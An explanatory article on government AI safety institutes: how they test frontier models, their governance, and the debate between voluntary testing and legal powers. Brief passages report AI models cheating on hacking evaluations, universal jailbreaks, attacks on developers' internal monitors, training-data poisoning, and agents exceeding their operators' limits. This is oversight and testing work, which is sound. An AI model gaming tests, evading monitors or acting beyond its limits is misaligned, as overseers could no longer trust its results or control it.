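# AI safety institutes: how governments and AI developers learn from testing together

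## What an AI safety institute is and how it tests a model

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments, including Japan's and Australia's, have since followed. Almost none of these institutes can compel a company to do anything. Usually, a company lets the institute examine a new model, often before release. The institute tells the company what it found, and the company decides what to change. Supporters expect companies to learn about flaws in their models and governments to learn which rules those models call for. Critics doubt that companies will act on bad findings when they are free to ignore them.

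Institutes mostly study frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable at the time. Their developers are the companies that train them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A single frontier model can write software, troubleshoot a chemistry protocol and operate a computer on its own, but its developer cannot tell what it can do from its code, so someone has to run the model to find out. A structured test of this kind is called an evaluation, and it can measure what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or adding a separate filter that blocks dangerous questions and answers.

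In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail so that someone can fix the weaknesses they find. Elicitation is the effort, tools and computing time that a tester devotes to getting a model to show its full ability. A model may fail a hacking exercise when given one plain request, then pass it with better instructions, a command line and many attempts. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless if the tester did little elicitation.

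### Origins and names

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the idea of an AI safety institute to Britain. The UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. In November, at the AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Governments at the summit signed a declaration that singled out risks at the "frontier" of AI, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

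*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), the UK institute's founding document, sets out its mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". Ministers wanted a state body for two reasons. Developers ran most evaluations of the most advanced models themselves, without a common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also required secret knowledge that only governments hold, such as knowledge about weapons. The department gave the institute three areas of work: evaluations, basic safety research and voluntary information sharing. Its early evaluations were to cover misuse by criminals and other attackers, harm to society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control over a model.

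The UK government renamed the body the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, as ministers shifted its focus towards crime and national security. In July 2026 the government abolished the institute's parent department and moved the institute to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

The US AI Safety Institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It is housed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST (2024) described the institute's task as developing tests, evaluations and guidelines. In June 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). In autumn 2026, after the president had started to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and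 Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

Other governments built their own versions, and the EU put similar work inside an office that also enforces a law.

| Place | Body and start date | Host | Main task | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Office, 2024 | European Commission | Enforcing the EU's AI Act; evaluating general-purpose models | Can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines |
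| Japan | AI Safety Institute, February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency | Evaluation methods, guides and testing tools | None |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, May 2024 (from a research centre of 2022) | Nanyang Technological University, with the state media and technology authority | Research | None |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body | Policy research and model evaluation | None |
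| Canada | AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Research and evaluation | None |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, January 2025 | Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security, with the economy ministry | Evaluation and security of AI | None |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced January 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Research on Indian data and languages, through universities and other partners | None |
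| Australia | AI Safety Institute, announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Testing and monitoring of advanced AI | None |
| China | Chinese AI Safety Network, by 2024 | No clear government host | Linking research organisations | None known |

The Chinese row describes the situation in 2024. Araujo and colleagues found that the network had little government involvement and no website in Chinese. They also found no clear sign that it had contributed to the projects it listed, which its member organisations might have carried out without it.

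Among the other institutes, Japan's is the best documented. It opened on 14 February 2024, according to the economy ministry's announcement, *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024). Twelve ministries and agencies now take part, including the defence ministry and the national police (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). On 8 and 9 October 2026, the institute held its first joint technical workshop with its South Korean counterpart, where 30 people from the two countries compared work on evaluation and red-teaming (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*).

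### The "first wave" and what became of it

In 2024 Araujo and colleagues grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a first wave. All three were part of government, which gave them authority, money and access to sensitive information. Their core staff were technical specialists. They dealt with the safety of advanced AI and left the rest of AI policy to other departments. None had regulatory powers, which, according to the study, spared them paperwork and political fights. Evaluations were central to their work and informed research, standards and cooperation with industry and other governments.

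By October 2024, only the UK institute of the three had published substantial work on actual evaluations. The US institute had detailed plans and about a dozen staff. Japan had said that its institute would do no research and development of its own, and Araujo and colleagues expected it to borrow tests from its partners.

Two years later, the lack of regulatory power is still the most accurate part of this description. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026 that nobody in the US federal government or at the developers has a legal duty to listen to the centre. The centre also lacks a secure legal basis. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted in May 2026 that some lawmakers had drafted bills to establish it in law, but none had passed.

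The focus on safety has changed a good deal more. The US centre says on its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, that it will conduct unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also says it will compare American systems with those of adversaries, search foreign models for hidden backdoors, and oppose foreign regulation that it considers burdensome for American companies. These duties make it partly a safety tester and partly an arm of trade and security policy.

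A narrow technical remit has not kept politics away. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that the White House removed a new director of the US centre within days in April 2026, that his successor left after a few months, and that by November the centre had no permanent head. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

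Japan has moved in the other direction, towards more technical work. In a February interview, Mynavi News' *日本のAIセーフティをリードするAISI* (2026), deputy director Kenji Hiramoto said the institute had about 20 full-time and 10 part-time staff, against roughly 200 at the UK institute. It still publishes open-source software for red-teaming and safety evaluation. In July the Japanese cabinet called for the institute to be significantly strengthened. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* linked the decision to rapid advances such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model.

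### Regulators, standards bodies and auditors

Most AI safety institutes are not regulators, though people often describe them that way. A regulator can order a company to hand over information or change a product, and can punish it for refusing. The UK government stated in its institute's founding document that the institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. The exception is the EU AI Office, which Variengien and Martinet (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes*, describe as primarily a regulator, with a safety unit that does the work of an institute. The Office can request information from model providers and apply sanctions, and the law guarantees it broad access to the models.

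The distinction between an institute and a standards body is less clear. A standards body writes general requirements or methods for many organisations to apply, while an institute produces findings about particular models. But one kind of work informs the other, and the US centre is part of a standards agency. In late 2026 the centre was seeking public comments, due by 22 February 2027, on draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, according to NIST. Hiramoto's institute in Japan also has a standards team, which is working out how to certify a product that software updates keep changing after it is sold.

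Private evaluators do much the same testing as an institute. Non-profit groups such as METR and Apollo Research were already building up the field in 2022 and 2023. They usually lack classified knowledge about weapons and attackers, and the influence of belonging to a government that could legislate. Araujo and colleagues think this influence probably helped the institutes negotiate access, since companies that refused a voluntary test might face a compulsory one later. Private auditors may still take on a larger role. In autumn 2026 American developers promised the president that they would let "independent auditors" check whether their systems work as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

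### A test round: access and preparation

The fullest public description of how an institute works is *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2024, about a year after its founding. The institute's staff presented parts of it as an ideal they had not yet reached. Later statements from the US centre fill in some gaps.

A round of testing starts with an agreement on access. In May 2026 the US centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, so all five major American developers were taking part voluntarily. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover tests before and after release, joint research, and work in classified facilities. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations,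 some of them on unreleased models. An institute needs no agreement if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then download and test it. The US centre assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai published its weights.

The institute next chooses which models to test. Because its staff was limited, the UK institute concentrated in its first year on models likely to match or beat the best then available. It judged this roughly by the computing power used in training, since more computing power tends to produce a more capable model. The institute acknowledged that this rule could miss other kinds of dangerous models. It also thought that one test before release was not enough, because a model can become more capable afterwards if its developer adds web search or lets customers train it further, or if outsiders discover a new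 way round its safeguards. Any of these changes would justify another test.

Testers design tasks by starting from a pathway to harm, such as a novice using the model to mount a cyberattack. For that example, they need prompts that a novice would write, and the UK institute suggested taking them from recorded sessions with such users. The tasks also need to cover the whole pathway, because the institute had found that a model's performance varied greatly from one area of cyber work to another, so failure in one area did not show that the model would fail in the rest. When an ability is too dangerous to test directly, testers use a harmless stand-in and ask specialists whether it resembles the dangerous task.

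In 2024 the UK institute used four kinds of test. The easiest to run is a set of questions that software gives the model and marks automatically. In an agent evaluation, the model receives tools and works through a task of many steps, such as finding a hidden piece of text (a "flag") inside a target computer system. In expert red-teaming, a specialist works with the model for an extended session, either following a set scenario or pursuing an open goal such as making a lot of money. The most laborious test is an uplift study, which compares people helped by the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Uplift studies come closest to testing what governments care about, whether the model makes a person more dangerous, but they are too slow to run for every risk.

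Because developers often want to release a model soon, the institute planned to use these methods in tiers:

- Light testing is automated. The tests run in a few days, and checking and reporting bring the total to one or two weeks.
- Standard testing follows if the light tests suggest a relevant jump in ability. It adds manual elicitation, new methods of attack and some expert red-teaming, and takes one to two weeks.
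- Elevated testing is for large jumps or worrying results. It includes full red-teaming and sometimes an uplift study, and can take several weeks.

The first tier is the weak point because if the automated tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody orders the slower tests that might have found it. The UK institute listed how reliably cheap tests can stand in for expensive ones as an open question.

To save time later, the staff write and review the whole plan before they receive the model. They fix the background, tasks, comparison groups and scoring, and draft the report of results, including the headline claims they expect to be able to make. They leave only the final prompts and settings open. The institute compared this to preregistration, in which scientists commit to a method before they see the data.

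### A test round: running, scoring and reporting

The developer then supplies the model, and what the testers can learn depends largely on the kind of access they get. The UK institute asked for both the version that customers will use and a "helpful-only" version, which has not learned to refuse harmful requests. If testers have only the customer version, they can see from a refusal that the safeguards held on that occasion, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. With both versions, they can measure separately what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. The institute also wanted to switch filters on and off, train the model further on specific tasks, and talk regularly with the developer's own testing team. According to NIST, American developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed.

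Such access is risky because an unreleased model is a trade secret, and one without safeguards could be dangerous. The UK institute gives access only to named staff who need it, and uses code names for each company and exercise until the model is released. In return, it wants developers to promise not to log its tests. A developer that kept the questions could train a later model on them, even by accident, and a good score would then mean little.

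Elicitation takes up much of the testing. Staff try different wordings and settings, train the model on similar material, break its safeguards, or build software that gives it tools and sends it back to a problem repeatedly. They tune these methods on separate tasks from those used for the final results, since otherwise they would overestimate the model. Underestimating it is the more common danger. In 2024 the institute admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined and well-funded attacker could.

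Multiple-choice answers are easy to score but not very informative. Open answers reveal more. Domain experts write a marking scheme for them, and a second language model applies it after staff have checked its marks against those of human experts. Hidden-flag tasks are simpler to score because the model either finds the flag or does not. Staff also give partial credit where they can, because governments would want to know if a model that failed to complete an attack had finished six of its eight steps. Judging whether the scores are alarming requires comparing them with those of human experts, novices or earlier models.

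The institute reports to the developer privately, ideally before the model is released. This is difficult because the developer needs enough detail to trust the finding and fix the fault, while the institute wants to keep its full method private. In 2024 the UK institute was still working out how to pass on findings that touched on national security. Governments learn about results through other channels. In the US, specialists from several agencies can join the tests and give feedback through a task force that the centre convenes.

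The developer then decides what to do. It can strengthen a filter, retrain the model to refuse, ask the institute to attack the repaired version, postpone the release, or release the model unchanged. Under a voluntary agreement, the institute cannot veto that decision.

The developer often decides whether to publish test results. Most of what outsiders learn about a particular round of testing appears in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and known risks. The UK institute has also published results, including tests of four large language models in its first year. The US centre used to release assessments too, but in June 2026 administration officials told it to stop while they implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In November ABC News still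 described the centre's research as unpublished, although it continues to publish guidance for testers. Outsiders therefore have to rely on system cards for American models. Transformer looked at the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and found several vulnerabilities credited to the UK institute and none to the US centre.

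## Voluntary partnership: the case for learning without regulatory power

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that nobody yet knows which safeguards will hold on the next frontier model or which tests will catch a dangerous ability, so a legislature that wrote detailed rules today would probably get some of them wrong. They think an institute should work with developers to find out what goes wrong before legislators write detailed rules. Scholars of regulation developed a general version of this argument, called experimentalist governance, long before the first institute opened. Under this approach, people set broad goals, local units try different ways to meet them, and everyone compares results, then revises both the methods and the goals.

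### Experimentalist governance

In "A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism" (1998), the legal scholars Michael Dorf and Charles Sabel proposed that local bodies be free to fit solutions to their own circumstances. In return, regional and national bodies would make them share what they learned with others facing similar problems. Without that duty, a country's many separate experiments would produce very little common knowledge.

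Sabel and Zeitlin (2007), in *Learning from Difference*, found the pattern across the EU, in fields as different as drug authorisation, maritime safety and pensions. It has four steps:

1. Central and local bodies together set a broad goal, such as "good water status", and agree how to measure progress towards it.
2. Local bodies pursue the goal in whatever way they think best.
3. In exchange for this freedom they report their results regularly and submit to a peer review, which compares them with others who tried something different.
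4. The participants periodically revise the goal, the measures and the procedure itself, and bring in new participants whose views they have come to need.

European telecommunications rules worked like this in the 2000s. Each national regulator had wide discretion, but it had to send any draft measure that could affect the single market to the European Commission and the other national regulators. A regulator that ignored a Commission recommendation had to explain why. Other fields used quite different arrangements, and Sabel and Zeitlin treat the four steps as functions that many kinds of institution can perform. They were describing a design, and they said the available evidence did not let them assess how well it worked.

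Sabel and Zeitlin name two conditions that make the cycle possible. The first, which they call strategic uncertainty, is that policy makers recognise that they do not know how to reach their goals, which gives them a reason to study other people's results. The second is that power is dispersed, so that no party can impose its preferred solution without taking account of the others, and each has a reason to argue and listen.

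Even then, the parties may have too much to lose from being honest with each other. A company that reports a fault may give a competitor or a prosecutor information to use against it. Experimentalist schemes therefore often rely on a penalty default, a harsh rule that applies if the parties fail to cooperate. According to *How Government is Learning to Deliver* (2013), a presentation by PEMANDU, the Malaysian government's delivery unit, the default typically takes away much of the parties' control over what happens to them and imposes some other regime.

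The fallback does not have to be good policy. Sabel and Zeitlin call it a "destabilization regime", and their examples include a return to traditional rules that everyone knows are unworkable. They distinguish it from an ordinary threat to legislate, which is credible because the state could write an adequate rule by itself if talks broke down. In an experimentalist scheme, nobody knows how to write that rule, and the parties cooperate because the fallback would be bad for all of them.

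### Gas leaks on the Norwegian shelf

*Regulation under Uncertainty* (Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen, 2015) traced the cycle through Norway's offshore oil and gas industry. Drilling combines new equipment and services from many independent suppliers, and the combinations can create hazards that neither the companies nor the regulator foresaw. The regulator, the Petroleum Safety Authority, specified what equipment had to do and left the design to the companies operating the fields. It refused to endorse any solution, since companies with an officially approved answer would have less reason to look for a better one. Operators stayed liable for accidents even if they had followed the guidelines.

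In 1996 the industry began to record every hydrocarbon leak above 0.1 kilograms a second, the rate above which dangerous accumulations easily form. Leaks grew more frequent until 2000, and the Authority began to publish the figures in an annual report on risk across the industry. Between 2003 and 2008 two projects aimed to reduce leaks. The industry's trade association used accident reports to classify the causes and suggest precautions. The Authority traced many leaks to badly trained staff and introduced courses on working with valves, flanges and fittings by hand. Leaks fell while the projects ran, then rose again.

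So the association went back to the accident reports. In a two-year project that began in 2011, it and the main operators examined 33 leaks from 2008 to 2012 that companies had investigated thoroughly. Equipment failure accounted for 20% of the leaks and manual work for 60%, much as earlier studies had found. The new finding was that in 59% of the faulty interventions, the mistake was made while preparing the job, before anyone touched the equipment. Someone might, for example, have used a manufacturer's drawing that no longer matched what was installed. Errors during the work itself explained only 27%, and a course on handling valves would not prevent mistakes caused by an outdated drawing.

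The companies and the association then wrote a common guideline on best practice, and the Authority gave it official weight by referring to it. They also drew up a standard questionnaire, because the old accident reports had been too inconsistent to compare. Investigators use it to examine each phase of a job, including the preparation.

Similarly, in 2006 the Authority surveyed seven operators and found that 18% of the barriers sealing their wells off from the surrounding rock were impaired. It added a colour-coded rating of well barriers to its annual report, and the industry set up a forum that produced guidelines on training and on handing a well over from drillers to production managers.

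Participation was the weakness. Companies joined the forums voluntarily, and some kept their managers away for fear of harming their reputation or revealing proprietary methods. No company had to use the questionnaire or act on the results. The gap in leaks between the best and worst companies had widened in recent years.

The Petroleum Safety Authority could issue orders and use coercive measures, according to its *Safety and responsibility*, but this legal power had not prevented failures either. In May 2010 gas rose to a platform in the Gullfaks field, and Sabel and colleagues judge that only a favourable wind averted a catastrophe. The communication breakdowns behind the incident closely resembled those behind a near miss on another platform in 2004. The Authority had demanded improvements after the 2004 incident but did not know how to help the companies learn, and its demands apparently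 led the big companies into a series of flawed reforms that added new risks.

### How far AI testing follows the same cycle

AI easily meets the condition of uncertainty. In a letter that Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited on 30 November 2026, the UK institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though this remained "highly uncertain". The institute also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

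Dispersed power is a poorer fit. The British government cannot impose a solution on its own, partly because no major developer is based in Britain, but a developer can usually release a model without Britain's agreement. The developer also knows more about the model. Sabel and colleagues argue that uncertainty erodes the information advantage companies normally have over regulators. This is only partly true in AI. Neither side can predict what a new model will do, but the developer holds the training records and can study the model for months before anyone outside sees it.

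Broad goals exist. Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recorded that ministers had encouraged developers to publish their safety policies. Three years later, Burnham named four "guardrails" in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Last, AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. These goals are about as broad as "good water status", but they do not yet have agreed measures of success.

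Developers are trying many approaches, since each designs its own safeguards and writes its own safety policy, but comparisons between them are much harder to find. The UK institute tests models from several companies, so its staff can see which approaches hold up best, but they cannot freely share what they learn. techUK (2024), a trade association, noted in February 2024 that the institute would keep detailed results and methods private to prevent manipulation.

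The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, pooled two years of research. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried, though the strength of protection varied greatly. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, had grown from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. A developer can see from such figures that it is behind, but to catch up it needs to know what the better-protected company did. Norwegian drilling managers discussed that kind of detail at monthly meetings, whereas AI companies have commercial reasons to guard it.

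Institutes have found it easier to compare their own methods. Their international network, with members from nine countries and the EU, met in Seoul in July 2026 as it completed its first guidance on best practice (AI Security Institute, 2026). In this peer review, though, testers review one another and not the companies whose products might cause harm.

AI has only the beginnings of an equivalent to the Norwegian leak register. In October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and evaluate AI agents. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits its operator set, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of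 one. If an outsider tricks the agent with a hidden instruction, the agencies do not count the resulting action as uninstructed. Companies need common definitions like these to compare their near misses. In Britain, ministers plan to amend a cyber security bill to cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

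Evidence that the whole arrangement produces learning could take three forms:

- **A repaired model.** The developer changes a safeguard because of a finding, and a new test shows that the weakness has gone.
- **A changed test.** The institute alters a method because its results had been misleading. In 2026, for example, UK staff found that agents scored differently when testers let them use more computing power. That becomes learning once later tests use the higher limits.
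- **A changed goal.** Government or developers revise a rule or an aim in response to what testing revealed. Burnham drew on the institute's letter when he called for an international agreement. A speech is a weaker result than an amended rule, but the finding did reach the person who sets the goals.

The number of evaluations or signed agreements measures activity, and an institute could run hundreds of tests without any of these changes following.

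### The UK institute's agreements and the case for them

The UK institute has built its work on voluntary agreements with developers. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security (September 2025), a research memorandum with Google DeepMind (December 2025) and a partnership with Microsoft (May 2026). The Microsoft work covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI. Whittaker writes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that the work with Anthropic and OpenAI was meant to help governments understand the risks better and help the companies secure their systems.

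The most persuasive argument for this arrangement is the depth of access it can produce. In November 2025 the institute reported on how a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 behaved in tests. In July 2026 its staff described attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI for misbehaviour. It has also done joint research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, on how attackers could corrupt a model by planting material in its training data. A law that orders a company to hand over a finished model is much easier to draft than one that makes engineers explain an unfinished monitoring system and help outsiders break it. Legislators would also have had to know in advance that such monitors were worth testing.

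An institute without regulatory power can also work faster. A regulator that can block a product generally has to give formal reasons and defend them on appeal. The UK institute can give a developer a provisional finding the day its staff make it, which matters when a release is close.

The case for voluntary partnership rests partly on candour, since company engineers will presumably speak more freely to a visitor who cannot fine their employer. American aviation weakens this argument because it has achieved candour under a regulator. In a programme that Sabel and colleagues describe, airline employees report their own departures from standard procedure and are assured of lenient treatment. Some of these departures may break the rules, and almost none would otherwise come to light. A committee from the airline, the union and the Federal Aviation Administration decides by consensus how to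 respond, and the regulator decides if they cannot agree. People seem to need a believable promise that honesty will not hurt them, and a body with legal powers can make that promise.

Recruitment is an even weaker argument against legal powers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with drawing top technical talent into government even though it pays less than the private sector. Researchers may well prefer investigating new models to checking compliance, but a regulator with a good research arm could offer them that work too.

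A stronger argument for voluntary testing is that it leaves the institute free to change its methods or discard a bad test. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Testers who discover cheating need to redesign their tasks quickly. If a company had needed to pass one of those tests to sell its model, every redesign would have changed the law for that company, and it would have had good reason to object.

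On 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute stated in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wanted to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort, working with developers and bodies such as the US centre to establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. The programme followed a September speech in which Burnham committed Britain to work towards standards for secure development and appropriate transparency.

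Its main concern was that AI had advanced faster than several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that some risks were now appearing during model development. A test shortly before release comes too late for those risks. Best practice for the development stage has to cover how a company runs its own research, where outsiders know least and a badly informed rule could do the most damage. The programme is therefore probably the strongest example of the experimentalist case in AI.

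It also resembles what the Norwegian companies did when they turned 33 leak investigations into a common guideline. But the Norwegian regulator then referred to the guideline, and operators already had a legal duty to run their installations safely. British best practice would start without that regulatory and legal support. Downing Street has said the institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

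### The missing penalty default

Critics can use experimentalist theory to argue against the voluntary model. If competing companies share their failures partly to avoid a worse outcome, known as a penalty default, Britain needs to be able to say what that outcome is. After the King's Speech of 2024, the UK government promised "binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". The prospect of those requirements could have served as a penalty default, but two years later ministers had still not gone beyond promises.

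In October 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary," according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, replied that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She said even incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack. A government's threat to legislate gradually loses credibility if the government repeats it for years without acting.

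There is also some evidence that the effects of light duties fade. Massachusetts and 13 other American states required companies to plan how to reduce their use of toxic substances, but not to carry out the plans. A study by Bennear, which Sabel and colleagues cite, found that planning cut toxic releases by 30%, but only for the six years after a state adopted its law. Companies apparently found the cheap improvements first and then had no reason to keep looking. The UK institute is three years old, so early repairs to AI models don't rule out a similar decline.

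In a 2012 critique, the political scientist Fossum took up the old question of how far experimentalism depends on the state's power to command. Sabel and Zeitlin think it depends on that power less than their critics assume. In 2007 they called the presence or absence of sanctions an "incidental feature" of particular processes. In their 2012 chapter *Experimentalist Governance*, they considered the approach particularly suitable for transnational fields, where no sovereign has the authority to set common goals. Britain's dealings with American developers look much like this. But the 2007 text also includes a rule of thumb that supports the critics. For every process without apparent legal sanctions, there is usually another in the same field where non-compliance can have draconian consequences.

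The best reply, using this rule of thumb, is that cooperation needs a penalty default, but the institute doesn't have to be the one to impose it. The Norwegian trade association couldn't compel anyone, yet its forums changed how companies worked while those companies also faced a regulator and strict liability. AI developers face outside pressure too. The EU AI Office can fine them, and a serious accident could bring laws much cruder than anything an institute would recommend and damage the reputations of careful and careless companies alike. Because this pressure comes from elsewhere, an institute can stay out of enforcement and do the work that needs trust.

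This is a good argument for keeping the institute separate from the enforcer, and I doubt a supporter of legal powers would reject it outright.

It gives no reason to do without an enforcer, however, and a default works only if it applies to the cooperation people want to protect. The Norwegian regulator monitored the same leaks and wells that the voluntary forums discussed. The EU's fines enforce duties to the EU, so a developer can meet all those duties and still turn British testers away. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic turned them away from its Mythos 5.1 model in September 2026.

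## Legal powers: the case for compelled access

Anthropic broke no British law when it denied the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The institute had no right to see the model, and ministers could not penalise the company. People who want testing backed by law regard this as the basic flaw of the voluntary approach, which works only until a developer has a strong reason to refuse. Developers are most likely to have such a reason when a model is unusually valuable or dangerous.

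### Who wants legal powers

The argument for legal powers is older than the institutes. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave three reasons for regulating frontier models. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning and escape notice. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use. Models can also spread quickly, which makes safeguards easier to get round.

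Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to give enough protection. They argued that governments would also need to set safety standards, require companies to register and report on their work, and enforce compliance. They suggested an authority that could punish breaches, or a licence that developers would need before releasing a frontier model and perhaps before building one. They warned that too much regulation could stifle innovation and that regulators could fall behind the technology. Staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft contributed to the paper, although contributors did not necessarily endorse all its claims.

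In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that the approach of the UK institute, then six months old, was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems are safe. It called for AI to be tested in the settings where people use it, jointly with the regulators of those sectors, and for statutory powers to replace voluntary access. Two months later the organisation published a longer study of evaluations, based on published research and interviews with developers, testers and academics. According to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, the study found that evaluations are useful but cannot establish on their own that a product is safe. This finding supports giving authorities tools beyond testing, but it is also a reason to avoid any law that makes a release depend on test scores alone.

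Two parliamentary committees addressed the case for compelled access in autumn 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that British regulators cannot test an AI system before its release or prevent a release they consider too risky. It wanted a single AI regulator with enforcement powers.

In November the Commons business and science committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, which the Society for Computers & Law summarises in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Developers had told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. It proposed a new regulator, separate from the UK institute, that could demand independent checks of safety claims,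 pause risky training, and delay or prohibit a release. A significant change to a model's abilities or safeguards would trigger a new assessment.

Some developers now want binding rules too. OpenAI has called for mandatory safety requirements, including independent assessments and rules for when development should slow or stop, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. TechRadar pointed out that rich companies can afford expensive compliance more easily than smaller rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included testing, auditing and independent evaluators in his principles for legislation, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. These statements make it less likely that developers would stop cooperating as soon as a law passed, but they don't commit either company to accepting a particular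 power, such as a British official's right to hold back a release.

### Persuasion with a sanction behind it

Regulators can combine legal powers with cooperation. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described how, using a pyramid. At the base, which is wide because most cases should end there, the regulator advises companies and tries to persuade them. If a company will not cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then to a civil fine, a criminal prosecution, the suspension of a licence and finally its permanent loss. It moves back down once the company cooperates.

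Ayres and Braithwaite start from the premise that some managers want to do the right thing while others obey only when it serves their interests, and that one company may employ both. Punishing every breach makes willing companies resentful, so they do only the legal minimum, while persuasion alone gives a calculating company no reason to comply. By starting with persuasion and escalating to penalties if that fails, the regulator can respond to how each company behaves.

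The moderate sanctions in the middle of the pyramid matter as much as the severe ones at the top. If a regulator's only sanction is to close a company, everyone knows it will rarely use it. A modest fine is a more credible threat, and the regulator would willingly impose it, unlike a penalty default.

Sanctions can also help the people inside a company who favour testing. A safety manager who asks for two more weeks has to persuade colleagues with sales targets, and a legal duty is harder for them to argue with than good practice. Staff at the UK institute can do everything at the base of the pyramid, but they have no stronger measures to use if persuasion fails.

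### A ladder of authority

Governments can give a testing body more or less authority. Each rung in the table changes what a developer risks by refusing.

| Rung | What the developer must do | What happens if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Nothing, though it may invite testers in | The testers go without, and the release goes ahead |
| Duty to notify | Tell the authority about a new model or a serious incident | A fine, if the authority finds out |
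| Duty to publish | Publish its safety policy or test results | A fine, and anyone can see that the document is missing |
| Right of access | Let officials or their chosen experts test the model | A fine, but the model can stay on sale |
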